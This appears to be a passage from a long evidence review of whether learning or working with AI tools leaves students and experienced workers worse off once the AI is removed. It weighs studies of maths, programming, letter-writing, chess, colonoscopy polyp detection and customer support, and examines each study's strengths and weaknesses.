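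Some students surely lost interest in school and turned to AI at the same time, which could explain part of the loss. But only five students who were not using AI had a fall this large over six months, so sudden falls of this size were rare. The loss was also greater among heavier users, at 5% for students who reported up to an hour a week and 30% for those who reported five hours or more. This is what one would expect if AI were the cause, but it may also be that students who care less about school use AI more. Overall, the evidence supports a substantial loss in this county, though the exact figure of 20% is less certain than its small margin of error suggests.

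### Word problems before and after ChatGPT

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. The records didn't show who used AI, so the study compared types of problems instead of people. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. This is much harder with ALEKS graph problems, which require the student to read a plot and manipulate it on the screen. If students had become quicker or the platform easier, completion times should have fallen for both types, whereas chatbots should mainly affect times on word problems.

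Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% in college courses, 31% in high school courses and 9% in middle school. It did not detectably change in fifth grade, where children have less freedom to use a chatbot. These figures come from 3.2 million problem attempts.

To see whether students had also learned less, the researchers examined a placement test that more than 400 US colleges use to decide which mathematics course a new student may take. Some students take it under supervision and others at home. Most of its questions depend on the student's previous answers, which would distort comparisons between years, so the researchers used only the extra question that the software assigns at random in each 30-question test.

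Relative to graph problems, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% when students were supervised and rose by 85% when they were not. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If 60% of students had been getting a problem right, a 25% fall in the odds would lower that figure to about 53%, and an 85% rise would raise it to about 74%.

A college would therefore conclude that students were getting better at word problems if it gave the test at home, and getting worse if it supervised the test. The unsupervised scores probably reflect a good deal of help from chatbots. Response times on word problems fit this explanation, since they fell at home and did not change under supervision.

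The researchers argue that no other explanation predicts opposite results in the two settings. That claim is too strong, because the two results could have different causes. Chatbot use during the test would explain the rise at home. The fall under supervision could come from something else that made word problems harder for new college students, such as weaker reading after the pandemic. This other cause would have to affect word problems more than graphs and begin around the time ChatGPT appeared. That is possible but would be a coincidence. The records for this comparison begin only in the second half of 2020, which leaves little time to see a trend that predates ChatGPT.

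The fall is also based on only 6,698 supervised answers, far less data than the study times, and its 95% interval runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. The students who took the placement test were not the ones whose study times had dropped, so nobody can check whether students who copied their homework later gave wrong answers. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill.

### People who ask for answers and people who ask for help

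An average loss can hide large differences between users, and three of the four teams looked for them. In the second fraction experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% had not used the chatbot. On the final problems, people who asked for answers solved 65% and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group. These differences alone don't establish that asking for hints is harmless or that asking for answers is harmful.

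Comparing these groups calls for caution, because the people who ignored the chatbot solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the control group, even though neither group had used AI. They were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with. The three easy opening problems had shown no significant difference between any of the groups, so they evidently did not measure everything that mattered. Presumably about 12% of the control group were similar to the people who ignored the chatbot. If they also solved 89%, the rest of the control group averaged about 75%, and the gap between the rest and the people who asked for answers is 10 points instead of 12. Other differences between people who want answers and people who want hints could shrink the gap further.

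Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their programmers' screens and found a similar divide. Seven people asked the assistant only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They averaged 65% on the quiz, level with the control group, and took 22 minutes. Four who let it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes and scored 39%. Four who kept asking it to find and fix their errors did worst, taking 31 minutes and scoring 24%. Two others had the assistant write the code, then asked it how the code worked, and averaged 86%.

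Groups this small provide little evidence about which habit is best. The direction of causation is also unclear. A programmer who is already lost may keep asking for fixes because he can't think of a better question.

In China, Strömberg and colleagues found that 81% of students who had used AI for more than five months finished an assignment in under 50 minutes, which almost no one without AI did. The students who finished this quickly had high homework scores and very low exam scores. AI users who took 50 to 65 minutes had higher homework scores than non-users who took equally long, and did about as well in exams. These slower AI users had not been better students before they started using AI. But their parents may have watched them more closely, or they may have known better how to study with a chatbot, so making the faster users spend longer on their homework would not necessarily help.

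The same pattern in three different groups makes it more likely that the way people use AI matters, but people in these groups weren't randomly assigned to ask for different kinds of help. The Turkish comparison of two tutors remains better evidence on this point.

### What the studies have in common

In all of these studies, people could get a complete answer whenever they wanted one, and none of the teams found that AI users did better on average once they were without it. Researchers who tested other tools, or other ways of using them, have sometimes found no loss or even a gain. The common result therefore applies to learners who can get complete answers on demand, not to all practice with AI.

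The studies have different weaknesses, which makes their agreement more convincing. The losses in the randomised experiments cannot be explained by differences between people who choose AI and people who don't, but they may have been gone by the next day. The school and test records cover years, but other causes are harder to rule out. Estimates of the size of the loss vary widely. The largest randomised experiment, the second one on fractions, found the smallest loss, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The programmers' loss was almost four times as large, in an experiment with less than a tenth as many people.

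| Study | People and comparison | With AI | Without AI | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1,222 US adults in three randomised experiments | More problems solved | 6 to 17 points fewer solved | Test within minutes; uneven exclusions in the first experiment |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers in a randomised experiment | No clear gain in speed | 15 to 17 points lower on a quiz | Few people; test straight after the task |
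| Strömberg and colleagues | 26,811 Chinese students, before and after first use | Homework scores up 18% | Monthly exam scores down 20% | Students chose to use AI and reported their own start dates |
| Rismanchian and colleagues | US placement tests, word problems against graph problems | Odds of a correct answer up 85% at home, where AI use was possible | Odds down 25% under supervision | No record of who used AI |

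## When do learners who practised with AI do as well or better without it?

Undergraduates who studied a new topic with ChatGPT knew more about it a week later than those who studied it without AI. Adults who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool wrote better ones by themselves the next day. Students learning to program have mostly learned about as much with AI as without it. These results come from randomised experiments, but so do some of the results showing losses, so a difference in method can't explain the disagreement. The tools, tasks and comparison groups all differed, and only a few experiments changed one of these at a time.

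### Studying a new topic with ChatGPT

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about one of three topics (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Just over half could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT open in a browser tab. The control group could search the web but not use AI. Everyone then answered five multiple-choice questions without help. About a week later, they returned to answer ten new questions and write a second essay, again without AI.

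On the first test, the control group scored 56.3% and the AI group scored 6.7 percentage points higher. On a longer test a week later, the control group scored 49.5% and the AI group scored 5.1 points higher, which is about half a question out of ten. Although the second gain is smaller in points, both equal 0.27 standard deviations because scores varied less on the longer test. Both gains are statistically significant, but the lower ends of their 95% confidence intervals are close to zero.

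Cheating may account for some of the first gain of 6.7 points. Students in the AI group were 12.6 points more likely to break the rules on that test, by their own admission or a proctor's report. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most about a third of the gain. Cheating would not by itself explain why the AI group still knew more a week later.

Essays written with access to ChatGPT were barely better than the control group's. In the second session, without AI, the former AI users wrote more clearly (by 0.30 standard deviations) and kept closer to the question (by 0.26). Their other ratings also rose, though not by enough to rule out chance. Judging only the first essays would have missed these gains.

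Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task. The control group spent 53% of that time writing, while the AI group spent about 48% writing and used most of the difference to read and search. ChatGPT did some of the AI group's drafting, though these students most often asked it for explanations. The tests covered facts and ideas that they had spent longer reading about.

About a third of the students who used ChatGPT had it do the work for them. Their essays were 0.54 standard deviations better than the control group's when they had its help, and 0.02 better a week later without it. Students who used it mainly to understand the material had an advantage of 0.05 at first and 0.22 later. Contractor and Reyes conclude that AI builds skill when students work with it but not when they hand the work over. This is plausible, but the students chose how to use ChatGPT, and the later estimate of 0.22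 is too imprecise to rule out zero. On the second knowledge test, the two kinds of user scored 0.29 and 0.19 standard deviations above the control group, so even the students who had ChatGPT write for them show no sign of having learned less.

Contractor and Reyes also collected results from 13 other randomised trials with students, and some are similar to their own. Medical students who reviewed orthopaedics for a week with ChatGPT scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on an unassisted exam than students who used ordinary internet resources. Dental students who did an assignment with ChatGPT instead of a literature search scored 0.52 standard deviations higher on a surprise test. Both trials were small, with 110 and 77 participants respectively.

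At least one experiment of this type found the opposite. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui randomly assigned 120 undergraduates who were learning about AI to study with ChatGPT or by traditional methods. Weeks later, the ChatGPT users remembered less, according to Dolan (2026) in *ChatGPT acts as a “cognitive crutch” that weakens memory, new research suggests*. Contractor and Reyes mention only two other experiments with a delayed test, both with positive estimates, so the evidence on retention is less uniform than they imply.

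### An AI tutor in place of a class or a human tutor

One of the largest gains comes from an introductory physics course at Harvard. Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues compared students who took a lesson at home using an AI tutor with students who took a lesson in class. Both groups knew the same amount beforehand. On a test after the lesson, the AI tutor group averaged 4.4 and the class group averaged 3.6, according to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). Miller and Kestin later described the learning gains as approaching a standard deviation.

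The class was a strong comparison for the AI tutor. Kestin teaches by active learning, in which students work on problems together while he gives feedback, and explanations come after they have struggled for a while. KQED reports that he gave the AI tutor the same activities and the feedback notes he had planned to use in class. The tutor also had instructions to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer.

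The AI in this experiment replaced an instructor and classmates, so the result shows that a carefully prepared AI lesson can teach more than a good class. It doesn't show that students learn more with AI than by working through the same problems alone. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning in Introductory Physics*, a commentary on the University of Virginia's teaching site, accordingly recommends such tutors for work outside class and not as a replacement for active learning. The Hechinger Report points out that the experiment involved fewer than 200 Harvard undergraduates in autumn 2023. These students are probably better than most people at studying by themselves.

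In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the mathematics platform Eedi report a trial that compared AI with expert human tutors among 165 students in five UK secondary schools. Some students chatted with LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, while a human tutor checked each message and could rewrite it. Others chatted with a human tutor alone, and a third group read a prewritten hint after a wrong answer and tried again.

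*Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, the registration of a later trial, reports that students who had worked with LearnLM, an AI supervised by human tutors, were 5.5 percentage points more likely to answer a new question correctly than students who had worked with a human tutor alone. The supervising tutors approved 76% of LearnLM's messages without substantive edits. The two groups had performed almost equally while help was available. According to Business Wire, students corrected a mistake straight away in 93.0% of cases with the supervised AI and 91.2% with a human tutor alone, so the later difference would have been hard to predict from success during the session.

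Because a person checked every message, the trial cannot show how well LearnLM would teach on its own. Eedi's *AI in education 7 five things I learned* describes the gain as short-term and says the trial is not definitive proof. A second trial, announced in Eedi's *Launched*, has 1,525 students and lasts 12 weeks.

A trial in Sierra Leone, included in Contractor and Reyes's survey, covered 48 mathematics classes. For eight weeks, some classes used the Guided Learning feature of Google's Gemini in half of their weekly lessons, while the rest had their usual lessons. The classes with Gemini scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on an unassisted test. In Nigeria, secondary students who practised English with a chatbot in teacher-guided sessions after school gained 0.24 standard deviations, though some of that gain may come from the additional teaching rather than the chatbot.

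### Writing letters and learning to program

Gains from practising with AI are harder to reconcile with the results of the Turkish students, who fell behind after doing so. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested practice with AI in an experiment with 2,238 people. Everyone rewrote a bad cover letter and took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as "less is more". Some then rewrote another letter with an AI tool, some did so alone, and some had no practice. The tool instantly turned a draft into a finished letter that followed the principles. Finally, everyone rewrote a new letter without AI and with copy and paste disabled.

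Participants who had practised with the tool wrote letters 0.38 standard deviations better than those who had practised alone, and the gap was 0.41 the next day. During practice, they had typed about a quarter as much and finished in 3.7 minutes instead of 4.2. When Lira and colleagues showed the study design to 150 other people, nearly two thirds predicted that practising alone would teach more.

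The group with no practice helps explain the result. A day later, the control group, who had practised alone for four minutes without feedback, wrote no better than people who had not practised at all. Practising alone had taught them almost nothing, so the AI group missed hardly any learning by using AI.

The AI group benefited from seeing a good example. In a further experiment, Lira and colleagues showed some participants a letter that the AI had revised, without letting them edit it. These people improved as much as those who practised with the tool, and the benefit lasted at least a day. A finished letter shows all the principles at work, so a reader can imitate it, whereas the answer to a fraction problem doesn't show how to solve the next one. This may be why seeing answers helped the letter writers but not the adults doing fractions.

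The size of the gain depends on who judges the letters. The main score measured how well a letter followed the five principles that the tool applied. Other raters, who chose which applicant they would rather interview, preferred the AI group's letters 54% of the time and those of people who had practised alone 50% of the time. In an experiment with 2,997 people, practice with AI beat personal feedback from professional editors by 0.20 standard deviations on the principles, but raters were equally likely to pick letters from either group, so some of what people learned from the tool was how to satisfy the scoring rules.

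Unlike the students in Turkey, these learners did not overrate themselves. The letter writers who used AI thought they had learned about as much as the others, but they had learned more. At Middlebury, students who had used AI estimated that it had raised their scores by 3.8 points, close to the measured 5.1, while the control group estimated a gain of 25 points.

The results for programming are closer to zero. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) reports two laboratory experiments in which German university students practised Python with or without ChatGPT and then answered 20 coding questions alone. Access to ChatGPT had no clear effect. Contractor and Reyes convert the differences to gains of 0.25 and 0.42 standard deviations, but with 107 students in one experiment and 69 in the other, either gain could be due to chance.

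An average near zero can also combine gains for some students with losses for others. Lex's *AI Meets the Classroom*, a set of notes on the first version of the paper, reports that students who asked ChatGPT for explanations understood the topics better, while those who asked for solutions understood them less well. Students who could copy and paste asked for three times as many solutions but no more explanations. But the average gain was smaller in the experiment where copying and pasting was accidentally restricted, so easier access to solutions did not go with a worse average.

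Younger beginners showed a similar result. Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023), whose trial is also in Contractor and Reyes's survey, taught Python to 69 children aged 10 to 17, some of whom had OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. The children with Codex did far better during training, by 1.67 standard deviations. When tested without it, they did about as well as the other children immediately after training and may have done slightly better a week later.

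### Do answers on request cause the loss?

GPT Tutor withheld answers and prevented nearly all of the harm seen with GPT Base, but it also had the correct solutions to work from. An experiment in chess clubs tests the effect of access to answers more directly. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani had more than 200 students train for 12 weeks on an app that gave automatic tips at key moments. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that they randomly assigned students to get either these tips alone or the tips plus help whenever they asked. The help on request revealed solutions, according to Poulidis in *AI-Enabled Chess Training*.

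Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that students with only the automatic tips improved by 64%, while those who could also ask for help improved by 30%. Some students in the second group seem to have noticed the problem. When the researchers asked them how they would like to train in future, 40% chose no tips at all, more than chose any other option (Glessmer, 2026).

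Since both groups had the same app and the same tips, the difference must come from the help on request. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of seeing solutions from the effect of choosing when to see them. Hints on request, or solutions shown at moments the app selected, might have had different effects. The experiment also had no randomly chosen group without AI. Glessmer notes that both groups learned more than students outside the study, who may have been less keen or trained less. Help on request could therefore have reduced learners' gains without leaving anyone worse off than they would have been without AI. Two of the three researchers also led the Turkish experiment, so the two results are not fully independent.

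An experiment in Munich found no advantage in a more restrained tutor. Bassner and colleagues (2026), as Contractor and Reyes summarise them, gave programming students a 90-minute Java exercise with ordinary ChatGPT, with Iris, a tutor that guided them step by step, or without AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise than the control group. A supervised test without AI showed that all three groups had learned about the same amount, with estimated differences from the control group of −0.01 standard deviations for ChatGPT and −0.07 for Iris. The researchers analysed only 275 of the 452 students assigned, which weakens the comparison.

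Control over the help may also suit some students better than others. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) describes two five-week experiments with physics homework, involving 387 students. Low achievers improved by 0.67 standard deviations when the system gave them AI hints, while high achievers improved by 0.38 when they could choose what help to get. Results for small subgroups like these often fail to replicate. Contractor and Reyes estimate effects on the final exam of 0.03 to 0.21 for all students together, none of them significant.

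Teaching students how to use a chatbot might work better than restricting it. Hou and colleagues (2026), whose study is also in Contractor and Reyes's survey, had 95 undergraduates review construction engineering with lecture slides only, with an AI assistant, or with the assistant and a structured method for writing prompts. On an unassisted test, students taught the method scored 0.86 standard deviations above the slides group, and those with the assistant alone scored 0.09 above it. Because the researchers assigned the method at random, this is better evidence that how people use AI matters than a comparison of users who chose how to use it. But each group had only about 30 students, so the true difference could be much smaller.

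### Does it help to try first?

Teachers often advise students to attempt a problem before they turn to AI. The Hechinger Report suggests that using AI after some initial thinking and drafting "could be a sweet spot in learning", but says researchers need to test the idea. Several results fit it, including those from Kestin's tutor, which urged students to try first, and from Eedi, where students got help after making a mistake. Both tools also differed from an ordinary chatbot in other ways, so the results may not be due to students trying first.

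The closest thing to a direct test suggests that students learn more with AI from the start than when they first have to read alone. Contractor and Reyes report this experiment, in which Fischer and colleagues (2025) had 334 university students in Berlin study two extracts from an economics textbook. One group could use an AI tutor throughout, another could use it only after reading alone for ten minutes, and a third had only the textbook. On an exam without AI, students who had the tutor from the start scored 0.34 standard deviations above the textbook-only group. Those who had to wait scored 0.13 above it, a difference that could be due to chance.

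The experiment is evidence against a general rule that later help is better. However, the students who waited spent ten minutes reading alone, which differs from struggling with a problem, and they also had less time with the tutor. For problem solving, the evidence for trying first still comes from comparisons of tools that differ in several respects.

### What the AI replaced

The table sets the main results beside three that found losses.

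| Experiment | Complete answers available? | Attempt required first? | What AI replaced | Comparison group | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base in Turkey | Yes | No | Solving practice problems | Practice with books and notes | Lower |
| Adults doing fractions | Yes | No | Solving practice problems | Practice alone | Lower |
| Programmers learning Trio | Yes | No | Writing and fixing code | Documentation and web search | Lower |
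| Contractor and Reyes | Yes | No | Some drafting | Study without AI | Higher |
| Lira and colleagues | Yes | No | Rewriting a letter | Practice alone | Higher |
| Lehmann and colleagues | Yes | No | Some coding practice | Practice without ChatGPT | No clear difference |
| Kestin and colleagues | After encouragement to try | Encouraged | A class | Active-learning class | Higher |
| LearnLM on Eedi | Only if a tutor approved the message | Help followed a mistake | Chat with a human tutor | Human tutor | Higher |

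Learners could get complete answers without trying first in experiments that found losses, in others that found gains, and in others that found no clear difference, so access to answers is not enough to cause a loss. The kind of work the AI replaced explains the results better. In the three experiments with losses, the AI could do the work that would have prepared people for the test. At Middlebury it took over some drafting while the students read more, and at Harvard it replaced a class but left the problems to the students. The letter writers handed their practice over to the AI, but that practice had little benefit.

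This suggests that people lose out when AI replaces something that would have taught them what the test measures. The letter experiment provides some experimental evidence for this, because its group without practice shows how little the practice helped. The other evidence comes from comparing studies that also differed in subject and in the participants' age and motivation. None of these researchers assigned some learners to use AI in place of practice and others to use the same AI in place of a lesson.

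The choice of comparison group also affects the averages. Contractor and Reyes combine 22 estimates from the 13 trials with four of their own and get an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The loss with GPT Base is the lowest of the 26 estimates and could look like an exception, but they left out experiments with professionals and online participants. This excluded the losses among the Trio programmers and the adults doing fractions, as well as the letter writers' gains. The loss in Barcaui's experiment is also missing, although the experiment seems to meet their criteria. The average describes only the trials they selected and is weak evidence of how often AI use leads to a loss.

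Study time may matter as much as the tool. The Middlebury students had little else to do in the laboratory, so they used the time they saved on drafting to read more. Contractor and Reyes warn that students who use AI to finish sooner might learn less overall, even if they learn more per minute. The students in the Chinese county did spend less time on homework once they used AI. Strömberg and colleagues see no conflict between the losses they found and the gains Kestin found, because motivated students with a well-designed tutor can learn more efficiently, while most teenagers with an ordinary chatbot use it to get their homework done.

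## Do experienced workers perform worse when AI is taken away?

Some may, but the evidence is limited and inconsistent. After four Polish clinics introduced AI, their experienced doctors found precancerous growths in fewer patients than before when working without it. In a Norwegian trial, doctors showed no clear change in detection rates after they stopped using a similar system. Customer-support agents whose AI assistant broke down still handled chats faster than before they first used it.

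Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, cites a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. Experienced workers, unlike beginners, already have the skill, so a drop in their unaided performance would suggest deskilling more than missed learning.

### How AI helps doctors find polyps

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the lining of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, to find and remove polyps (small growths) before they turn into cancer. Adenomas are a common type of polyp that can become cancerous. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the percentage of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates tend to develop fewer cancers later.

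Computer-aided detection is software that analyses the video during a colonoscopy and marks anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor then decides whether it is one. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which the detection rate was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it.

Results in ordinary practice vary more. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried the software for three months, saw no significant difference and stopped using it. But *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals that found higher detection rates among doctors of all skill levels. All these figures are for performance with AI help.

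### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. As part of a randomised trial, the centres switched it on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

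The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, some in the three months or so before AI was introduced and the rest in the three months or so after. They also reported results for days when the AI was on.

| Period | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference, as the adjusted odds ratio of 0.69 corresponds to a fall from 28.4% to about 21.5%.

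Detection with AI was also lower than before, so this was not a reversal, though that smaller difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have become worse at finding adenomas, with the software making up for about half of the loss. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate with or without AI.

If the first explanation is right, it also affects how to read the randomised trials. The doctors' detection rate was 28.4% before they had AI. In the later period, it was 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it, so data from that period alone would show a gain from AI but not the earlier, higher rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that other trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unassisted performance had already declined. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's control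 group had been using AI.

### What else changed that winter

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes between the two periods. One large change in Poland was that the country suspended its colonoscopy screening programme from 1 January 2022 until December. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards.

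Patients from a waiting list may differ from those the centres would otherwise have seen. Busier doctors may also inspect the bowel more quickly. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which Zhou considers an important gap because shorter inspections could lower detection. The first period also fell mostly in autumn and the second mostly in winter, so a seasonal difference in who comes for a colonoscopy would look like an effect of AI.

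Statistical adjustment can remove only part of this problem. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, but it was also younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and younger people have fewer. The researchers accounted for age only by whether patients were under 60, so a 59-year-old counted the same as a 30-year-old. They also didn't know why more than a third of patients in each period had come for a colonoscopy.

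The Polish study didn't include similar clinics that never introduced AI. They would have made a useful control group, like the students in the Chinese county who never used AI.

The fall was also uneven across centres. Detection fell by 12.1 and 8.4 points at the two centres that began with the highest rates, 39.7% and 29.4%, but by only about 4 points and 1 point at the two that began at 22.9% and 21.7%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the weaker centres had less to lose. They acknowledge that the pattern could also be regression to the mean, because a centre with an unusually good autumn will tend to do worse in winter whether or not it changes anything.

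The doctors found about the same number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods (0.062 before and 0.063 after). This suggests any additional growths they missed were mostly the less dangerous kind. However, advanced adenomas are rare enough that the study could have failed to detect a substantial change.

### Lost skill or less careful looking?

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. The analysis includes only about 39 AI-assisted colonoscopies per doctor, which seems too few to erase an ability built over thousands of procedures. Habits could change much faster. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors moved their eyes less while watching colonoscopy videos with AI. Zhou points out that the experiment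 did not test whether this habit persists once the AI is off.

Another possibility is that doctors moved their effort elsewhere. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study. A doctor who trusts the software to spot polyps might concentrate on exposing every fold of the bowel or on judging which growths matter. They argue that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when AI is absent or wrong. The Polish study did not measure how doctors divided their attention, so this remains a guess. An adenoma missed on a day without AI is just as bad for the patient whether the doctor lost skill or shifted attention, but attention is probably easier to restore.

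Three of the Polish study's authors, replying to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to determine whether the effect is real. That description is fair, because the study gives a reason to look for deskilling but does not establish that it happened.

### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

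| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after vs before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors became neither better nor worse at working without AI, but the trial was not precise enough to rule out either change. For the experienced doctors, the interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so it includes a fall nearly as large as the one in the Polish study. A rough calculation from the two studies' odds ratios suggests that the difference between their results could be due to chance. These odds ratios account for differences between doctors but not for changes in their patients, more of whom had symptoms in the last phase.

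The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the software and not used it effectively, and some found its sound signal disturbing. If these doctors largely ignored the AI, they had little chance to become dependent on it, so their steady results are weak evidence about doctors who rely on it.

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI and appeared to keep more than half of the gain after it was removed. Most of that apparent improvement comes from a change in which doctors did the procedures. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the last phase, and two of those three had the lowest detection rates in the group from the start. If each doctor had done the same share of procedures as in the first phase, the final rate would have been about 30%, slightly below the original 31.9%. The odds ratio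 of 1.03 takes this change into account.

These doctors were still early in their careers, and their last-phase procedures came an average of 17 months after their first-phase ones. If doctors like them normally improve in that time, an unchanged detection rate could mean they learned less than they would have without AI. They may have had little left to improve, though, since Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after their first 300 colonoscopies. A control group of similar doctors who never had AI could have shown how much improvement to expect.

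The Norwegian and Polish results could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may be temporary and wear off after AI is gone. The two studies also counted different things. The Norwegian measure left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would not have detected a loss confined to the smallest ones, and the Polish results suggest that any loss was mainly in less advanced growths. The Norwegian doctors judged size by eye, and the measure did not require a laboratory to confirm that a polyp was an adenoma.

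### Three years at a Japanese hospital

A larger study is more like the Polish one, because its doctors also kept working both with and without AI. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a single centre that installed the software in half of its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, half with AI and half without, after matching the two groups on patient characteristics. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part.

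Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived kept improving without it, while the others showed no significant change. But as Pedersen and colleagues point out, doctors can improve through ordinary practice over three years, and that improvement could hide some harm from AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that otherwise finds the results reassuring, notes that the study team included developers of the software. The editorial contrasts the results with a loss in Poland "especially among less experienced endoscopists", but that description is wrong because all the Polish doctors were experienced.

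Doctors in the Japanese study found significantly more large adenomas in the rooms without AI, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. Another possibility is that sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI despite the matching, since a doctor is less likely to overlook a cancer than a small polyp. If the letter is right, the problem is with assisted performance, not lost skill.

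*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, treats the loss of unassisted skill as an early signal, not a demonstrated effect. It relies on the Polish study for this and does not discuss the Norwegian trial among its main sources. That trial and the Japanese study make a large, lasting loss among experienced doctors less likely, but a small or temporary one remains plausible.

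### Customer support during outages

One test comes from customer support, where nobody planned to take the AI away. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a company that sells business software. The company gave some of them a large language model assistant that read each customer chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. With the assistant, they resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, while the most skilled became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

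The assistant occasionally stopped working for a few minutes to a few hours, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these outages to see how agents performed without it. Agents who had been using the assistant still finished chats faster during outages than they had before getting it, even after the researchers adjusted for time in the job. The gain was larger for agents who had used it longer and for those who had followed its suggestions more closely. On average, then, agents improved both with the assistant and during outages, and they seem to have learned something from its suggestions.

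An outage has an advantage over a planned test because agents cannot prepare for it or choose when it happens. They are also still serving real customers, so they have their usual reasons to do well. Technical faults are unlikely to mainly affect agents who are good at working without AI, although faults might be more common at busy times.

But outages are rare, which makes the estimates less precise, and they are short. An agent who copes for an hour may still remember suggestions from that morning and knows the assistant will soon be back, so he might not do as well after a month without it. The outage analysis also measured how long chats took, and faster chats are not always better. Since newer agents had the most to learn, the average gain is weak evidence about whether the best agents got worse.

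### What a worker can learn from the tool

The Polish and Norwegian studies tested similar tools, while the support assistant did a different job. The table compares what the AI showed users in each study and how long they used it.

| | Poland | Norway | Customer support |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Marks possible polyps | Marks possible polyps | Suggests replies and documents |
| What a user could learn | What an overlooked polyp looks like | What an overlooked polyp looks like | How to solve a problem and explain the solution |
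| Exposure | About three months, on some days only | About 180 procedures per experienced doctor and 90 per less experienced doctor | Months of daily work |
| Test without AI | Days when the AI was off | After the AI had gone | Unexpected outages |
| Result without AI | Lower detection | No clear change | Faster chats |

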